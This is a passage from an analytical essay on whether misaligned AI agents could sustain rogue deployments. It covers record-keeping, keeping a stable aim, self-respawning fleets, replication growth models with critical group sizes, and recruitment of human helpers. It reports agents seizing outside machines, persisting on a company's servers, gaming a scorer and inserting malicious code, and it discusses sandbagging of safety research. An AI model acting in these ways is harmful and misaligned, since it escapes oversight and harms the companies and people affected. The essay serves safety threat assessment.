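Theft could replace earnings, as it did for GTG-50029, which used stolen access keys, although a person built the program that found them. The July agents also took over a machine outside OpenAI and used it for internet access. Taking over such a machine is much easier than obtaining one that can run a capable model, and few servers reachable from the internet have the right processors.

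### Keeping accurate records

Direct evidence is scarcest on whether an unsupervised system can check its own records. Palisade's chain hardly needed records, because each copy passed on the original prompt and the next one attacked a new machine without having to know what earlier copies had learned. The chain repeated the same job, so it doesn't show that successive copies could carry out a plan that develops over weeks.

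A developing plan would need notes that stay accurate. Both the puzzle tests described earlier and the July agents' shared mistake suggest that keeping notes accurate is hard.

Anthropic staff reported that Claude Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its work when it received new information and to manage week-long tasks with the usual amount of ambiguity. None of the 16 surveyed thought that better tools could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Newer models can do longer tasks, but mostly ones with a clear test of success.

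An unsupervised system would get clear feedback on some steps, such as whether a copy of itself runs, but no such feedback on whether its plan was sensible.

### Keeping the same aim

An aim can be stored in a model's weights, in its instructions, or only in the context of the session where it arose. If it is in the weights, every instance has it without anyone passing it on. Anthropic looked for dangerous aims of this kind that would show up consistently across many situations in Claude Opus 4.6, and found none.

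Instructions are easy to copy, but instances may not follow them equally well. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first machine, never at the second, and 78% of the time at the third. The wording and targets varied, so the differences aren't pure chance, but they do show that identical weights and broadly similar instructions don't guarantee that the next instance will comply.

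Anthropic considered what would happen if a session of Claude came across something that made it misaligned. The session would be very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within its own context window, so it would have to spread its aim to other instances in plain text. Anthropic argued that if the text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably see it in time to stop it.

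The July incident supports only half of that argument, because OpenAI's responders had noticed the agents' messages in June but didn't stop them. People have to recognise what they are seeing and then decide to act.

That incident also shows that agents with the same task can disagree about how to pursue it. In the interview, Cotra describes an agent that came up with experiments in which volunteers risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked. When its run was nearly over, it agreed to do a harder version and then backed out, reasoning that the risk to its own task wasn't worth it. Another agent asked for two more hours on its task, but gave in when a coordinator pressed it to keep its promise.

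Perhaps an operation can last without a stable aim. Cotra suggests that a rogue group set up to help other agents cheat could evolve into one that mainly perpetuates itself. Over time, the groups left would be those that are good at staying in operation, whatever their original purpose. If so, an operation without a stable aim would be less likely to achieve its original goal, but it could be just as hard to stop.

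### Recovering from losses

Agents have built software that recovers by itself. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, quotes a technical report in which Hugging Face says the July agents built a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes" on its servers. Deleting the individual programs wouldn't have been enough, so Hugging Face had to wipe one of its main clusters and rebuild it. But the fleet seems to have consisted of ordinary programs that maintained access to the servers, which is what "persistence" means in security. Neither investigation reports that the fleet restarted any of the agents that stopped on July 12.

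Replication offers another kind of recovery, because a group can lose members as long as it replaces them. Crawley and Tanaka describe this with an equation from ecology. Let *N* be the number of active systems, τ the time one attempt at adding more takes, *q* the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ the average number of systems a success adds, and μ the share of systems lost during that time. Then

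$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

and the group grows only if κ*q* is greater than μ. A system counts as a new member only if it is running and can help to add others, so an idle copy of the weights doesn't count.

Suppose a third of attempts succeed, as with Qwen3.6-27B in the laboratory, and each success adds one copy. The group then grows if copies survive for more than three attempts on average. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy would have to last only about one and a half to three hours. If only one machine in a thousand on the open internet were as suitable as the ones in the laboratory, a copy would have to survive for about 3,000 attempts, or two to four months. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and an agent could give up on unsuitable machines much faster, but the example shows why success in the laboratory is weak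 evidence of survival outside it.

If the systems work together, their chance of success can rise with their number. Crawley and Tanaka model each attempt as a search through possible steps, in which a larger group can search further. Their assumptions lead to

$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_1)N^{-a}$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that a single system succeeds and *a* measures how much extra members help. The group then has a critical size. Below it, losses exceed additions and the group dies out. Above it, the group grows, even though no individual has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

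Suppose one system succeeds 10% of the time and the group needs 25% to replace its losses. The critical size is about 38 if *a* = 0.05 and about 6 if *a* = 0.1, so we can't say much about the threshold until somebody measures *a* for this kind of work. If the threshold exists, tests on a few agents could miss it, so Crawley and Tanaka propose testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments.

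They present this as a toy model, and two of its assumptions favour growth. The first is that a larger group is no easier to find, though they note that the loss rate could rise with size. The second is that one joint success lets every member add new systems. If a success instead added a fixed number *K*, because the group had found a limited supply of computing, the group could still persist but wouldn't explode. It could never settle above *K*/μ members, which would be 200 if each success added 20 systems and a tenth of the group were lost each time.

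### Assessments since the July incident

Cotra said in the interview that if agents couldn't already set up a hidden and persistent rogue deployment, they quite likely could within six months, unless security improved dramatically. She added that this depends on each company's security, which she doesn't have the expertise or inside knowledge to judge fully.

She worries most about deployments inside AI companies. In her scenario, between a hundred and ten thousand rogue agents run unnoticed on a small share of a company's computing power. The company hands more and more of its research to AI and trains new models every few weeks, which the rogue agents recruit. The agents don't need to earn money, find machines or improve themselves, because the company unknowingly does all of this for them. This makes the scenario more plausible than survival outside the company, but the company could also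 end it by discovering the agents.

The July agents were apparently not trying to do this. Patel argues that they may already have been able to, since many computers are no better protected than Hugging Face's. Cotra agrees that researchers lack good upper limits on what these agents can do.

In August, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). That estimate covers much more than rogue deployments. METR planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, which should give a better comparison with the spring.

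Evidence about what AI systems are inclined to do is weaker than evidence about what they can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified self-replication tasks, an area it tracks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts to replicate. But other researchers have provoked attempts. In one 2025 study, over half the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and came under pressure in their work. A model's inclination to replicate may therefore depend on its situation, as it seems to have done in July.

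### Whether long persistence is necessary

All of this assumes that a misaligned system would have to keep an operation going. There are three reasons to doubt that.

Copies of the same model may act alike without sharing any memory. Patel says of the July agents that, with the same model and nearly the same prompt, "it's like one guy, really". The two separately founded message boards fit his description. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes a danger that would need no communication between instances. If a model were inclined to do safety research badly, each instance could take easy opportunities to make mistakes, and the damage would add up across thousands of sessions. Anthropic thought in February that this was unlikely to make a particular experiment take more than four times as long, because people were still involved in all critical parts of the work. It expected that protection to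 weaken as AI took over more of the research.

But a shared disposition can replace only some of the notes. It can give each instance the same aim, but not the knowledge of which login works or how far the last instance got. Copies can therefore more easily cause harm that adds up from many small, similar actions than harm that requires a long series of dependent steps. They also have to share the disposition, and an aim that every instance has should be easier for the developer to find in tests than one that appears in a single odd session, unless the model behaves differently when tested.

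Some harms also need only one run. Anthropic reported in September that each of the cybersecurity incidents it had assessed involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 test runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the runs. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately made the tests permissive, with internet access and no filters against cyber misuse, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But companies run their models a very large number of times, and if one run in 10,000 caused serious harm, 100,000 runs would produce about ten cases.

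The length of a single run limits how much harm an agent can do, but less than it used to. Anthropic argued that most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, which leaves time to respond. This was more reassuring before agents could run for several days. Even a short run can leave something lasting behind, such as malicious code that works without the agent or a copy of the weights on an outside server.

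A system might also get people to supply what it lacks. They could restart it, open accounts, pay bills and notice when it had gone off course. Some might do this knowingly, for money or because they shared its aim, and others without realising what they were helping. OpenAI's staff unknowingly helped the July agents by launching more of them. Someone could also release a replicating system on purpose and then leave it alone. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from a system that acts on its own initiative.

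The evidence that an AI system could recruit knowing helpers is weaker than the evidence that it could use unwitting ones. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on AI persuasion as "weakly plausible", based on few studies or narrow experiments, and persuading someone in an experiment is much easier than keeping a helper for months. Recruits might also report the system. If each of ten recruits independently had a 5% chance per month of doing so, the system would have less than a 5% chance of going unreported for six months. With a single recruit, the chance would be about 74%, so a system might do better with one committed helper than with many.

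A misaligned system might also be able to sustain an operation with one committed helper. The misuse campaigns lasted for weeks with operators who often spent little time on each stage. If the system could find someone willing to do the same work, it wouldn't need to meet all six requirements by itself, and those campaigns would be much more direct evidence of what it could do.
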